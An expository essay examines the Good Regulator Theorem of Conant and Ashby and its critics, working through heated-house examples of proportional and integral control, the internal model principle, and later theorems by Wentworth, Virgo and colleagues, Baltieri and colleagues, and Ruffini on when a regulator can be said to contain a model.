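Conant and Ashby concluded from their theorem that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment. They compared the study of the brain with the study of the heart. Two hundred years earlier, people had assumed that whatever the heart did was right. Hydraulic engineers had since learned enough about pumps to say what a heart ought to do and to measure how efficiently it does it. Conant and Ashby thought that scientists could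 now treat the brain in the same way, taking it as given that the brain models its environment and asking only how efficiently it does so.

The theorem doesn't support this. It applies only to regulators that achieve the lowest possible entropy, not to ones that are merely good. Conant and Ashby gave no evidence that any brain achieves this minimum, and no way to decide which outcome's entropy to measure. The theorem also assumes that the regulator has access to the state, whereas a brain has to work from what its senses detect. And because it describes a finished regulator, it can't show that learning proceeds by forming models. The homeostat tried settings at random until it found ones that worked.

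Even without these problems, the conclusion would be modest. The reflex that jerks a hand back from a hot surface pairs each skin temperature with a response, which is all that the theorem requires of a model. If this is what modelling the environment means, to claim that brains must do it is only to claim that an animal's behaviour should depend on its surroundings, which few people have ever doubted.

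The law of requisite variety supports the more useful conclusion that if an animal keeps a quantity much steadier than the disturbances alone would leave it, its responses must carry information about those disturbances. The law also gives the minimum number of bits. When a cow's blood stays at nearly the same temperature in sun and in snow, a physiologist could in principle estimate the weather from the heat its muscles and liver produce. This constrains the cow's nervous system. But Dretske called this kind of information indication, and Ramsey would reply that a state can carry it and still be only a link in a chain of causes.

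The physicist James Crutchfield has revisited the 1970 paper using later work on nonlinear dynamics, information theory and computational mechanics, which studies how systems store and process information. His *Requisite Complexity* treats current research on complex systems as a revival and extension of Wiener's cybernetics. He sees it as a main lesson of twentieth-century mathematics and physics that prediction and design are inherently difficult, partly because of chaos. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present state soon becomes a large error in predicting the future. The 1970 theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the regulator has the state without having to measure it.

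### How later writers have used the theorem

Many writers on the brain have cited the theorem as if it proved Conant and Ashby's conclusion. Thobani collects examples from several fields. Seligman, Railton and colleagues cited it in 2013 as proof that a brain needs internal models to regulate its dealings with the environment well. They were writing about prospection, the ability to form expectations and simulate possible futures. But a golfer who keeps the putter at 63 degrees whatever happens satisfies the theorem without simulating anything.

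Piantadosi cited the theorem in 2021 using a stronger notion of model, in which the model's workings mirror those of the system. Thobani also lists works by the neuroscientists Anil Seth (2015) and Michael Graziano (2020, with colleagues) and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett (2017) that cite the theorem, its counterpart in control engineering, or both. Atkeson expressed the same belief in robotics in 2020, when he advised new graduate students that learning an optimal policy, the best rule for turning what a robot has observed into what it does, entails learning a model.

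According to a commenter on Wentworth's post, Frith and Metzinger cited the theorem in an argument about punishment. The argument is that a person who tries to avoid punishment is trying to regulate how society behaves. To succeed, the person has to take in a model of what society wants, and this model then begins to regulate the person, who may feel driven to punish himself. The commenter found the general argument plausible but thought the mathematics had little to do with it. That seems right, because someone who has learned which acts bring punishment could avoid them all without knowing why people object to them.

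Arguments like these may still reach true conclusions about brains, but they need other evidence, such as experiments in which an animal acts on something it can't currently sense. The claim that regulation always requires a model also faces apparent counterexamples. Researchers in artificial life, who build and simulate lifelike systems, have produced many that perform tasks "with apparently no model in sight", as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*. Virgo and colleagues take this as a sign that the 1970 theorem does not easily extend beyond its restricted setting, and offer a different theorem in its place.

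When a definition turns out to cover almost everything, Thobani says, one can look for a better definition, abandon the concept, or accept that it covers far more than anyone expected. He takes the first option and proposes that an internal model should make predictions that represent variables in the system, and that the agent should be able to use these predictions to guide what it does. By this standard, the controller with the outdoor sensor has no model of the house, because it converts a temperature into a heater setting without predicting anything. The controller that starts heating at 5:34 so that the house will be warm by seven much more plausibly has one, because it predicts how fast the house will warm up and uses the prediction to decide when to start.

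## Controllers that cancel a steady disturbance, and the internal model principle

A controller that keeps a running total of its past errors can bring a house to exactly 20 °C and hold it there in steady weather, despite Conant and Ashby's objection that feedback always leaves some error. The total settles at a value that depends on the outdoor temperature, which the controller cannot sense. A theorem from the 1970s explains why such a controller needs something like this total.

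### Heating in proportion to the error

Replace the thermostat in the heated house with a controller that can set the heater anywhere between 0 and 3 kW. Let e = 20 − T be the error, the number of degrees by which the house is too cold. Under proportional control the heating is a fixed multiple of the error, here

u = 0.5e kilowatts.

When it is 5 °C outdoors, the house settles at 17.5 °C. At that error of 2.5 degrees, the heater supplies 1.25 kW, which adds 2.5 degrees an hour, exactly offsetting the heat the house leaks. At −5 °C outdoors, the house settles at about 15.8 °C. It can't settle at 20 °C in either case, because an error of zero would turn the heater off.

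A higher multiple, or gain, shrinks the error without removing it. At 5 kW per degree the house settles about 0.3 degrees too cold on the 5 °C day. But the heater then goes from off to full power over a range of 0.6 degrees, so the controller is nearly a thermostat again. In a real house, where heat takes time to reach the sensor, a high gain can also cause swings like those Maxwell analysed in governors. According to *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018), engineers understood this trade-off by the 1930s because of research at the Bell Telephone Laboratories.

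### A running total of the errors

Now add a second term, z, which accumulates the error:

u = 0.5e + z

dz/dt = 0.2e.

z rises by 0.2 kW an hour for every degree that the house is too cold, and falls at the same rate when the house is too warm. Engineers call this integral control. The widely used PID controller combines proportional and integral terms with a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing.

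Suppose the house has settled at 17.5 °C and someone switches on the new term, starting from zero. As z grows, the house warms and the error shrinks, which slows the growth of z. After six hours the house is within about 0.2 degrees of 20 °C. It can come to rest only at 20 °C, since z keeps changing at any other temperature. All the heating then comes from z, which has to match the leak:

z = 0.1(20 − T_out).

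That is 1.5 kW when it is 5 °C outdoors and 2.5 kW when it is −5 °C. Anyone who reads z can calculate the outdoor temperature as 20 − 10z.

The feedforward controller with the outdoor sensor, which used the same formula, let the house cool to 15 °C when the leak rose to 0.3. With the accumulator, z rises to 2.25 kW and the house returns to 20 °C. But 20 − 10z now gives an outdoor temperature of −2.5 °C when the actual temperature is 5 °C, because z settles at the heating needed to hold the house at 20 °C, which depends on the leak as well as the weather.

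The accumulator works because it copies how a constant disturbance behaves. A steady outdoor temperature satisfies dT_out/dt = 0, and when the error is zero, z satisfies dz/dt = 0. The designer builds in only the fact that the disturbance is constant, and the errors bring z to the right value. Because the accumulator stores the effect of past errors, the controller can keep heating when the current error is zero.

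### Day and night

Suppose next the outdoor temperature swings between 0 and 10 °C every 24 hours. To stay at exactly 20 °C, the house needs 2 kW of heating at the coldest hour and 1 kW at the warmest. But if the house stayed at exactly 20 °C, the accumulator would have no error to add up and would stay constant, so it couldn't supply heating that rises and falls. The indoor temperature instead swings by nearly 0.6 degrees either side of 20 °C.

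The remedy is a part of the controller that oscillates with the same period. Let ω = 2π/24, about 0.26 per hour, and add two stored values, p and q:

dp/dt = ωq + 0.2e

dq/dt = −ωp

u = 0.5e + z + p.

When the error is zero, p and q drive each other like the position and speed of a frictionless pendulum, and p rises and falls once every 24 hours. The equations allow this swing to have any size and timing, and errors adjust both until p adds 0.5 kW at the coldest hour and subtracts 0.5 kW at the warmest. The house then stays at 20 °C day and night.

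This controller has a better claim to contain a model than the one with the outdoor sensor, because someone who read z, p and q at noon could work out the outdoor temperature at midnight if the cycle continued. But the oscillator cancels only cycles of exactly 24 hours, so a disturbance with a period of 30 hours would need another oscillator.

### The principle and its conditions

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, showed that controllers need such copies, and they published a second paper on the principle in 1976. It applies under these conditions:

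- The system is linear, so doubling all the inputs doubles their effects. The house meets this condition while the heater is within its limits.
- The disturbances belong to a known family, such as all constants or all 24-hour waves. An equation called the exosystem generates the family, but the designer need not know which member will occur.
- The loop is stable, so the effects of a passing disturbance die away.
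- The error goes to zero, and it still does so after small changes in the system, such as a larger leak.

A controller that achieves this must use feedback from the regulated quantity and contain, inside the feedback loop, what Francis and Wonham call a "suitably reduplicated model" of the disturbances' dynamics. The model is "reduplicated" because a controller for several quantities may need several copies of it. The same requirement applies to a changing set point that the controller has to follow.

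For constant disturbances, one can see why without the full proof. Once the error is zero, a feedback controller receives the same signal on a cold day as on a mild one, but it must supply 2.5 kW on the cold day and 1.5 kW on the mild one. It must therefore be in a different state on each day and stay in that state while the error is zero, as an accumulator does.

The last condition is essential. A heater fixed at 1.5 kW holds the house at 20 °C when it is 5 °C outdoors, with no feedback and no model, but only until the rate at which the house leaks heat changes. The controller needs no model of a disturbance that fades by itself, such as a cold draught from a briefly opened door. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) therefore states the principle for "unstable" dynamics, which here include constants and steady oscillations as well as disturbances that grow.

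An internal model does not help if the loop is unstable. If someone connects the accumulator backwards, so that cold makes z fall, z still holds steady at zero error, but the house's temperature moves further and further from 20 °C. When the loop is stable, the converse of the principle also holds. According to Isidori and Marconi (2008), in *System Regulation and Design, Geometric and Algebraic Methods*, feedback and an internal model are then enough to keep the error at zero when the system changes.

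Isidori and Marconi place this problem between two extremes. A controller that could measure every disturbance as it happened would have an easier task, but they consider this unrealistic. If nothing is known about the disturbances, a designer can at best hope to keep the error within some bound.

Bin, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, describe the principle as a template for many theorems. Engineers mostly use it to design controllers, while biologists can use it to decide what to look for. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* must adapt to sudden changes in the concentration of attractive chemicals to find its way towards them. If it adapts completely, and still does so when its internal chemistry varies, a biologist has reason to look for something in the cell that adds up the error over time.

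### When the system is not linear

An electric heater is a simple example of a nonlinear system, since its heat is proportional to the square of the voltage. To make the heat follow a smooth 24-hour wave, the controller has to make the voltage follow the square root of that wave, which has a slightly different shape. That shape is a sum of waves with periods of 24 hours, 12 hours, 8 hours and so on, so a controller with one 24-hour oscillator cancels most of the disturbance but not all of it. An accumulator still cancels the effect of constant weather, because a constant voltage gives constant heat.

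In a nonlinear system, the controller has to reproduce the input that cancels the disturbance, and this input may look different from the disturbance itself. Isidori and Marconi prove a version of the principle in these terms. If a controller brings the error to zero, then its internal dynamics, with the error held at zero, must be able to generate every input needed to cancel the disturbances. However, Ruffini (2025) notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that no complete nonlinear counterpart of the principle is generally available without further conditions on the system.

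In *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2020) consider a disturbance with a known period whose shape may be slightly distorted in any continuous way. They show that no smooth controller with a finite number of internal variables can robustly bring the error to zero in every such case. Sunlight through the windows of the heated house is such a disturbance, because it repeats every 24 hours but its exact shape depends on the trees and curtains. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi recommend a weaker goal, such as keeping the error small or removing the main 24-hour wave. Natural disturbances rarely come from a short list of exact waves, so for animals the weaker goal is probably the relevant one.

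### A Bayesian reading

Cognitive scientists often use "internal model" for something that seems quite different, a set of beliefs that the brain updates by the rules of probability. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) relate the two using Bayesian filtering, a method for keeping track of something hidden that changes over time.

Bayesian filtering repeatedly predicts how something hidden may have changed, then corrects the prediction using a new observation. Suppose each day is cold or mild, and there is an 80% chance that the next day is the same. An observer can't see outside but knows that the heater works hard on 90% of cold days and 20% of mild ones. The observer starts by thinking that cold and mild are equally likely.

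1. On Monday the heater works hard. The probability that Monday is cold rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%.
2. The prediction for Tuesday is 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 69%.
3. If the heater works hard again on Tuesday, the probability rises to about 91%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 22%.

Baltieri and colleagues begin with a version of the principle that Wonham and others developed for systems that change in discrete steps. They identify four assumptions:

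1. An environment acts on the regulated system, nothing acts back on the environment, and the controller senses only the regulated system.
2. Wherever everything starts, the regulated system eventually reaches its target and stays there.
3. Once the target has been reached, the controller runs by itself, and what it senses no longer affects it.
4. Each state of the environment then goes with exactly one state of everything together.

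Wonham calls the third assumption "error feedback", and Baltieri and colleagues call it a strong assumption. It fails in a draughty house where the temperature is allowed to vary a little around the set point, because the controller has to keep responding to hold the temperature within that margin.

Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption "hard to motivate in practice". It holds for the house with one accumulator, but it can fail if the house has two heaters, each with its own accumulator. When it is 5 °C outdoors, the heaters may settle at 1 and 0.5 kW, or at 0.2 and 1.3 kW, depending on where they started, so the weather no longer determines the state of the controller. Without the fourth assumption, Baltieri and colleagues can still prove that the controller models the entire settled system, including the house and the controller itself, rather than the weather alone.

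Under this definition, a counter that cycles from 1 to 7 and advances at midnight models the calendar, because every date corresponds to one number and the correspondence still holds after both advance by a day. If Monday is 1, one can interpret the number 3 as the belief that today is some Wednesday. This belief is a set of possible dates without probabilities.

Baltieri and colleagues prove that every model of this kind can be read as a case of Bayesian filtering, though a very simple one. The beliefs never overlap, because no date is both a Wednesday and a Thursday. Observations never alter them, because the counter moves from 3 to 4 whatever happens. The filtering is still consistent because it uses a model coarser than the real world, in which any Thursday may follow any Wednesday. Under that model, seeing today's date in a newspaper would not narrow down tomorrow's.

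In the heated house, the settled accumulator counts as a belief that it is 5 °C outdoors, and the oscillator as a belief about the current point in the daily cycle. The prediction step is there, but nothing corresponds to the difference between 91% and 22% on Tuesday. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the control engineer's definition of a model is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view. They also say the model is a map that an outside designer draws between two systems, so their theorem doesn't show that the controller contains a mechanism for inference.

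### Does a stored value that tracks the weather count as inference?

The 2025 result covers only a controller that has settled. While the house is still warming up, errors change z, which looks much more like learning from evidence. Isidori and Marconi point out that an internal model has the same form as an observer, a device that estimates the hidden state of a system from measurements. An observer runs a copy of the system and corrects it by the difference between the expected measurement and the actual one. In dz/dt = 0 + 0.2e, the zero is the copy of the weather, which is constant, and 0.2e is the correction.

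But the error is the difference between the temperature and the set point, and the set point is the temperature the owner wants, which is not always the temperature one should expect. Suppose it is a steady 5 °C outdoors, the house has been at 17 °C overnight with z at 1.2 kW, and the owner turns the dial up to 20 °C. Over the next few hours z rises to about 1.67 kW before settling at 1.5, so the formula 20 − 10z would give an outdoor temperature that fell from 8 °C to about 3 °C and then rose to 5 °C. An observer with a correct equation for the house would have predicted exactly this rate of warming, so its estimate of the outdoor temperature would not have changed.

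The accumulator also combines every possible cause in one number. If someone leaves a 0.5 kW oven on, z falls by 0.5 kW, just as it would if the weather became 5 degrees warmer. And z doesn't indicate how plausible its value is. On a night at −15 °C, full heating can only keep the house at 15 °C, so z rises by 1 kW every hour. By the time it reaches 11 kW, the formula gives an outdoor temperature of −90 °C. A Bayesian filter that started with ordinary expectations about the weather would assign that temperature almost no probability.

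So z is an estimate in the sense that past errors have adjusted it to match something the controller can't sense. It is hard to call it a belief about the weather in particular, because the controller can't distinguish the weather from the oven or the window frames. Whether this counts as inference depends on whether inference requires telling possible causes apart, which the accumulator can't do.

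The oscillator does better on Ramsey's test, which asks whether a state stands in for something as a map does. Suppose the temperature sensor fails after the house has settled, and the controller receives an error of zero from then on. The heating will still rise every night and fall every day, and the house will stay at 20 °C as long as the weather repeats the same cycle. The controller is using p in place of the weather, and if a cold front arrives, the mismatch between p and the outdoor temperature explains why the house gets cold. The errors set the size and timing of the heating cycle, but the designer supplied its period. Wonham says that the principle represents only a "primitive 'intelligence'" and leaves adaptation and learning open. Engineers have built adaptive controllers for linear systems that don't need to be given the period, so more of the match with the weather comes from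 the errors and less from the designer.

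## Later theorems on when a regulator can be said to have a model

Under the 1970 theorem, any function from states to actions counts as a model, and the internal model principle applies only to controllers that remove the error completely. Later researchers have looked for a better definition of a model under different conditions. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, asks what information a regulator has to keep if its task is specified only later. Virgo and colleagues ask what beliefs an observer can consistently attribute to a regulator. Ruffini asks what one can infer about a regulator from how much simpler it makes a system's behaviour.

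### A memory that has to serve several tasks

A regulator that can't see the state of a system may still have evidence about it. Wentworth assumed that it takes the action with the highest expected utility, given its evidence. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same probabilities for the system's states, the same actions are best in both cases, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. (Wentworth wasn't sure that this holds for regulators that minimise entropy, because their best response to one piece of evidence can depend on their responses to others.) The simplest optimal regulator could still be a memorised list of responses.

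He split the evidence in two to get a stronger result. The regulator receives some information, stores part of it and loses the rest. It then learns which task it faces and has to act using only its memory and this new information.

Suppose a heating controller receives one of four possible readings in the evening and decides the next morning whether to heat the house before breakfast. Heating costs either 50p or 75p, and the controller receives the price only in the morning. An unheated house on a cold morning bothers the owner as much as losing £1, so heating is worthwhile if £1 times the probability of a cold morning exceeds the price.

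| Evening reading | Probability of a cold morning | Best action at 50p | Best action at 75p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Heat | Heat |
| B | 60% | Heat | Don't heat |
| C | 60% | Heat | Don't heat |
| D | 20% | Don't heat | Don't heat |

If the price were always 50p, the controller would only need to remember whether the reading was D. With two possible prices, it must also distinguish A from B, because the best action at 75p is different for each. It never needs to distinguish B from C. The smallest memory that allows the best decisions therefore has three values, one for each probability.

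The general proof has the same two parts. If two readings lead to the same probabilities, the best action is the same in every task, so a memory that distinguishes them is larger than necessary. If they lead to different probabilities, the best actions differ in at least one task, so a regulator that confused them would do worse there. The contents of the memory therefore match the possible probability distributions one to one. This requires four conditions:

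- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, on average.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to keep some of it until it acts.
- Storing information is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can.
- The tasks are varied enough that any two different distributions call for different actions in at least one of them.

The last condition is demanding. If some readings gave a probability of 85%, the controller would need to distinguish them from A only if the price could fall between 85p and 90p. In a reply to a commenter, Wentworth stressed that the regulator doesn't need to store a fact about the system that affects the results without changing the best strategy. For example, the controller doesn't need to store the fact that a pipe is about to burst if the pipe will burst whatever the controller does.

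The third condition rules out a controller that stores the letter of the reading. That controller would decide equally well, and one could work out the probability from its memory, but the memory would also record the useless distinction between B and C.

Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem doesn't determine how the memory encodes the probabilities. The controller could store 90%, 60% or 20%, or it could store one of three instructions: heat at either price, heat only at 50p, or don't heat. Both memories carry the same information, but the instructions look much less like a model of the weather. Wentworth acknowledged this and told a commenter that he was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of the system as well as doing its job. His theorem also doesn't apply to an ordinary thermostat, which responds to each temperature at once and always has the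 same task.

### Good sets and regulating sets

The theorem that Virgo and colleagues presented at a conference on artificial life in October 2025 does cover the thermostat. It requires neither optimal decisions nor minimal memory. The regulator and its environment are two machines that change in steps, with no randomness. In each step:

1. The regulator's state x determines its action, a = r(x).
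2. The action and the environment's state y determine the environment's next state and a sensor reading, (y′, s) = e(y, a).
3. The reading and the regulator's present state determine its next state, x′ = u(x, s).

The regulator never has direct access to y. It has only the readings, which may leave much about the environment uncertain.

An observer then chooses a good set, G, which contains every acceptable pair (x, y) of a regulator's state and an environment's state. Because G contains pairs, the goal can concern the regulator's state or the environment's. For a thermostat, G contains the pairs in which the room is at an acceptable temperature. For a cow, G contains the pairs in which the cow's blood is at an acceptable temperature, whatever the weather.

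A regulating set, here Q, is a set of pairs that meets three requirements:

- It contains at least one pair.
- Every pair in it also belongs to G.
- If the regulator and environment start at a pair in Q, the next step takes them to another pair in Q. (Virgo and colleagues call such a set forward-closed.)

A regulator is good if it has a regulating set, Q. Once the two machines are at a pair in Q, they stay in Q, and therefore in G, forever. This standard is modest because it requires success only from some starting points.

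A simplified version of the heated house illustrates the definitions. The temperature rises by one degree per step when the heater is on and falls by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat has two states, heating and resting. It switches to heating if the new temperature is 19 °C or below and to resting if the new temperature is 21 °C or above. Otherwise it keeps its state. The owner accepts any temperature from 19 to 21 °C.

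G then contains six pairs, since either state can go with any of the three temperatures. Two of them lead out of G, because a thermostat heating at 21 °C takes the room to 22 °C and one resting at 19 °C lets it fall to 18 °C. The other four form a cycle: heating at 19, heating at 20, resting at 21, resting at 20, and back to heating at 19. These four make up the regulating set, so the thermostat is a good regulator.

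### Turning the set into beliefs

A belief map ψ assigns to each of the regulator's states a set of environmental states, which an observer interprets as the ones that the regulator considers possible. To construct it, the observer collects the environmental states that appear alongside each x in the regulating set:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in Q}.

For the thermostat, heating becomes the belief "19 or 20" and resting becomes "20 or 21".

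Not every assignment of this kind is acceptable, because beliefs should change as a careful person's would. Suppose someone knows that the environment is in one of the states in a set B, takes action a and receives reading s. That person can work out which states are now possible:

update(B, a, s) = {y′ : e(y, a) = (y′, s) for some y in B}.

Virgo and colleagues also allow the person to forget, which means believing in a larger set than the evidence requires. The person may not exclude anything that is still possible. A belief map is consistent if the regulator's beliefs follow these rules for every state and every reading:

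update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

The table checks the thermostat, assuming that its sensor reports the new temperature.

| Belief before | What the action makes possible | Reading | What a careful person would conclude | New state and belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "19 or 20" (heating) | 20 or 21 | 20 | 20 | Heating, "19 or 20" |
| "19 or 20" (heating) | 20 or 21 | 21 | 21 | Resting, "20 or 21" |
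| "20 or 21" (resting) | 19 or 20 | 20 | 20 | Resting, "20 or 21" |
| "20 or 21" (resting) | 19 or 20 | 19 | 19 | Heating, "19 or 20" |

The conclusion always lies within the new belief, so the map is consistent. The careful person always knows the exact temperature after a reading, but a device with two states can't track three temperatures, so it keeps just enough of the reading to determine its next action. Still, a reading can change the device's belief, whereas no reading could change the beliefs of the settled controllers in the Bayesian interpretation of the internal model principle.

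McCarthy ascribed different beliefs to a thermostat. On his account, a thermostat that is heating believes the room is too cold. Here it believes the temperature is 19 or 20, both acceptable to the owner. It never believes that anything is wrong, and it acts so that this will still be true after the next step.

### The theorem and its proof

The goal needs a map of its own. Virgo and colleagues define a normative map, φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}, which lists the environmental states that are acceptable when the regulator is in state x. They call a regulator "subjectively" good if its belief map is consistent, every belief lies within what the normative map accepts, and at least one state has a belief that isn't empty. (An empty belief rules out every possible environment.)

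Their theorem is that a regulator is good, with good set G and regulating set Q, exactly when it is subjectively good with the maps φ and ψ built from those sets. The proof matches the three requirements for a regulating set with the three conditions on beliefs:

1. Take any y in ψ(x), so that (x, y) is in Q. The next pair is (u(x, s), y′). It is in Q exactly when y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)). If this holds for every pair in Q, then every state that the update leaves possible is in the new belief, which is what consistency means. The same reasoning works in reverse.
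2. Q contains a pair exactly when some state has a belief that isn't empty.
3. Q lies inside G exactly when ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x.

The proof is short because ψ is just another way of writing Q. The proof doesn't identify a part of the thermostat that works out what is possible, and none is needed, because the switching rule already produces the right sequence of states. The theorem's strength is that it applies to every good regulator, whereas the 1970 theorem applied only to the simplest optimal ones.

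A system can also regulate itself. If a cow keeps its own blood at the right temperature, the regulating set pairs states of the cow with states of its surroundings, so the beliefs are about the surroundings even though the goal is entirely about the cow. Virgo and colleagues say this may be surprising and suggest a link with enactivism, a school of cognitive science that traces meaning to an organism's need to keep itself alive.

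The beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, and Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend the theorem to random systems. If a rare draught could cool the simplified room from 19 to 15 °C, for example, no set of acceptable pairs would be safe from every draught. The thermostat would no longer be a good regulator by this definition, even though it would work well almost every day.

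### A doorstop and a detective

Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop, which holds a door open without sensing or doing anything, to show how little their theorem can require. Since a doorstop has only one state, it has only one belief, which is the whole regulating set. If that set contains every situation in which the door is open and will remain open, the belief is roughly "the door is safely open". The belief never needs to change, because the door will still be safely open after the next step.

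Thobani's putter, fixed at 63 degrees, is a similar case. Virgo and colleagues accept that a doorstop has a model in their sense but call it trivial, because the belief does not depend on the doorstop's state. They do not think this interpretation is necessarily sensible to take seriously.

A detective at the other extreme searches for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect remains. The detective's beliefs depend on what the witnesses said and determine whom the detective questions next. Virgo and colleagues expect the model their theorem attributes in such a case to reflect real knowledge. They describe the detective as "intertwined" with the environment, meaning that success depends on complex feedback between the two, but they don't offer a measure of intertwining. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop, since it has only two beliefs and each leads to a fixed action.

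This also explains how some robots and simulated agents succeed without an evident model. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small vehicles whose light sensors were wired directly to their motors, so that a vehicle might turn towards a lamp. Randall Beer, a researcher in artificial life, simulated agents that carry out simple tasks using small evolved neural networks. These vehicles and agents seem to contradict Conant and Ashby's theorem, because they don't appear to contain a model of their surroundings.

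Virgo and colleagues reply that these agents do have models, in the sense of their theorem, but a model can be more or less trivial. In a simple Braitenberg vehicle, the only state might be the latest pair of sensor readings. An observer could interpret one pair as the belief that the lamp is to the left, but the belief would last only until the next reading. Agents like these rely on their bodies and surroundings for much of their success, so they need to keep track of less.

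The reply removes the contradiction but limits what the theorem shows. Someone who says that a vehicle needs no model usually means that it contains no map or stored description of the room, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt that. Virgo and colleagues say that their models arise from a system's dynamics and are not meant to explain them. Ramsey could accept the theorem and still object that calling a detector a representation adds nothing to the explanation.

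### Being a model and having one

Anil Seth and the psychologist Manos Tsakiris (2018) also distinguish being a model, as a governor can be for an outside observer, from having one. To have a model in their terms, a system must have states that encode prior beliefs, meaning expectations that new evidence can revise. The detective has a model of the crime in this sense.

Virgo and colleagues class their theorem as one about having a model, because the regulator's states encode beliefs. They add that the other label is also arguable, because the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the regulator. The observer chooses which part of the world to treat as the regulator, what its goal is, and which regulating set to use.

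The simplified thermostat shows how much depends on these choices. The definitions are nearly symmetrical, so one could also read the four pairs the other way round. The room would then "believe" that the thermostat is heating at 19 °C, that it is resting at 21 °C, and that it may be doing either at 20 °C. Baltieri and colleagues found that one could swap the roles of engine and governor in the same way.

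The beliefs attributed to the thermostat also depend on which regulating set is chosen, and nothing about the thermostat determines that choice. If the owner accepts any temperature from 17 to 23 °C, the cycle of four pairs is still a regulating set, and under it heating still means "19 or 20". But the largest regulating set now includes more starting points, and under that set heating means "anything from 17 to 22" and resting means "anything from 18 to 23".

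An observer can't attribute just any beliefs to a thermostat, however. If the simplified thermostat is connected backwards, so that it heats when the room is at 21 °C or above and stays off at 19 °C or below, the temperature leaves the acceptable range from every starting point. There is then no regulating set, so no choice of beliefs can make the thermostat subjectively good in that house. Virgo and colleagues follow Dennett in holding that observers can choose whether to adopt the interpretation, but that the pattern that makes it work is real.

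Their framework also allows the regulator's model to differ from its actual environment, so it can handle the case of the lamp that warms the thermostat's strip by 4 degrees. The room then moves between 15 and 17 °C while the readings run from 19 to 21. If the observer uses a model of the house without the lamp, the model allows all these readings, and the thermostat's beliefs update consistently although they are always false. If the owner put the lamp there on purpose, the observer can include it in the model, and heating then corresponds to the true belief that the room is at 15 or 16 °C.

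If the wires to the heater are cut, the room cools to 18 °C while the thermostat is heating. The thermostat's belief was "19 or 20", and under its model heating could lead only to 20 or 21, so the reading is impossible according to its beliefs. The consistency rule places no limits on what the thermostat may believe after an impossible reading. It goes on heating with the belief "19 or 20" as the room gets colder, and it has no state for discovering that its model is wrong.

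### Simplicity as evidence of a model

Ruffini circulated his theorem in October 2025 and published a revised version in February 2026. It starts from recordings of what a system does and uses their Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a recording x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A short program can print a thousand zeros, but printing the results of a thousand coin tosses almost always takes a program of about a thousand bits.

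Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as two programs that interact. The information they share is

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R),

which is how many bits one saves by describing them together. He says that the regulator contains a model of the world if M is greater than zero. As Ruffini explains in the published version, this does not require a working copy of anything. The shared bits might concern how quickly a room cools, what kinds of disturbance occur or where the set point is.

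To measure success, he compares a recording made while the regulator is working with one made while it is off. The gap

Δ = K(recording with R off) − K(recording with R on)

is the number of bits by which the regulator simplifies the recording. If it is positive, the regulator is good.

His theorem concerns someone who sees the recordings and asks which pair of programs produced them. Before seeing anything, this person gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a mathematical form of preferring simple explanations. The argument then takes four steps:

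1. Given the recording x with the regulator on, the probability of a particular pair is roughly 2 to the power K(x) − K(W, R).
2. By the definition of shared information, K(W, R) equals K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R).
3. The world program can produce the recording with the regulator off by itself, so K(W) is at least about as large as that recording's complexity.
4. Putting these together, and dropping K(R) because it can only lower the result, gives

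P(W, R | x) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant.

If the gap is 20 bits, a pair that shares 10 bits has a probability of at most C/1,024, and a pair that shares 15 bits has a probability of at most C/32. The more a regulator simplifies the recording, the lower the limit on the probability of explanations in which it shares little information with the world.

Ruffini applies this to a household thermostat that switches on and off at different temperatures. The thermostat lacks the accumulator that the internal model principle requires, so it has no model in that sense. But he says its rule still carries a very compressed model, because the rule reflects that heating warms the room and that the room's temperature changes slowly.

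A large gap doesn't prove that a particular thermostat contains a model. Ruffini himself describes a world that prints only zeros if the regulator's first few signals match a simple pattern, and otherwise prints a long random string. A regulator can send the right signals while sharing almost no information with that world, just as someone can silence a noisy machine by pressing its off switch without knowing anything about what is inside.

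Ruffini answers that such coincidences are improbable, and concludes that the shared information is very unlikely to fall far short of the gap. The thermostat is a counterexample to that conclusion. Suppose a year of temperature recordings has a complexity of 5,000 bits with the thermostat off and 1,000 bits with it on, a gap of 4,000 bits. If the thermostat's program is only 200 bits long, it can't share much more than 200 bits with anything. Under the theorem, the true explanation has a probability of at most about C × 2⁻³⁸⁰⁰.

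That number is correct. Ruffini's world is deterministic, so its program has to include the whole year's weather, and any particular year's weather is extremely improbable in advance. But there are enormously many possible years, and one of them will happen, just as some ticket wins a large lottery even though each ticket is very unlikely to win. The theorem limits the probability of each explanation separately, so it doesn't show that explanations with little shared information are improbable when taken together.

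No program can compute K for every recording, so Ruffini recommends estimating it with an ordinary file compressor and repeating the comparison under different conditions. Ruffini also warns against recordings that are already simple when the regulator is off. If it is a steady 5 °C outdoors, for example, an unheated house stays at 5 °C, which is easier to describe than a temperature that keeps moving between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. The gap is then negative, and a good thermostat counts as a bad regulator.

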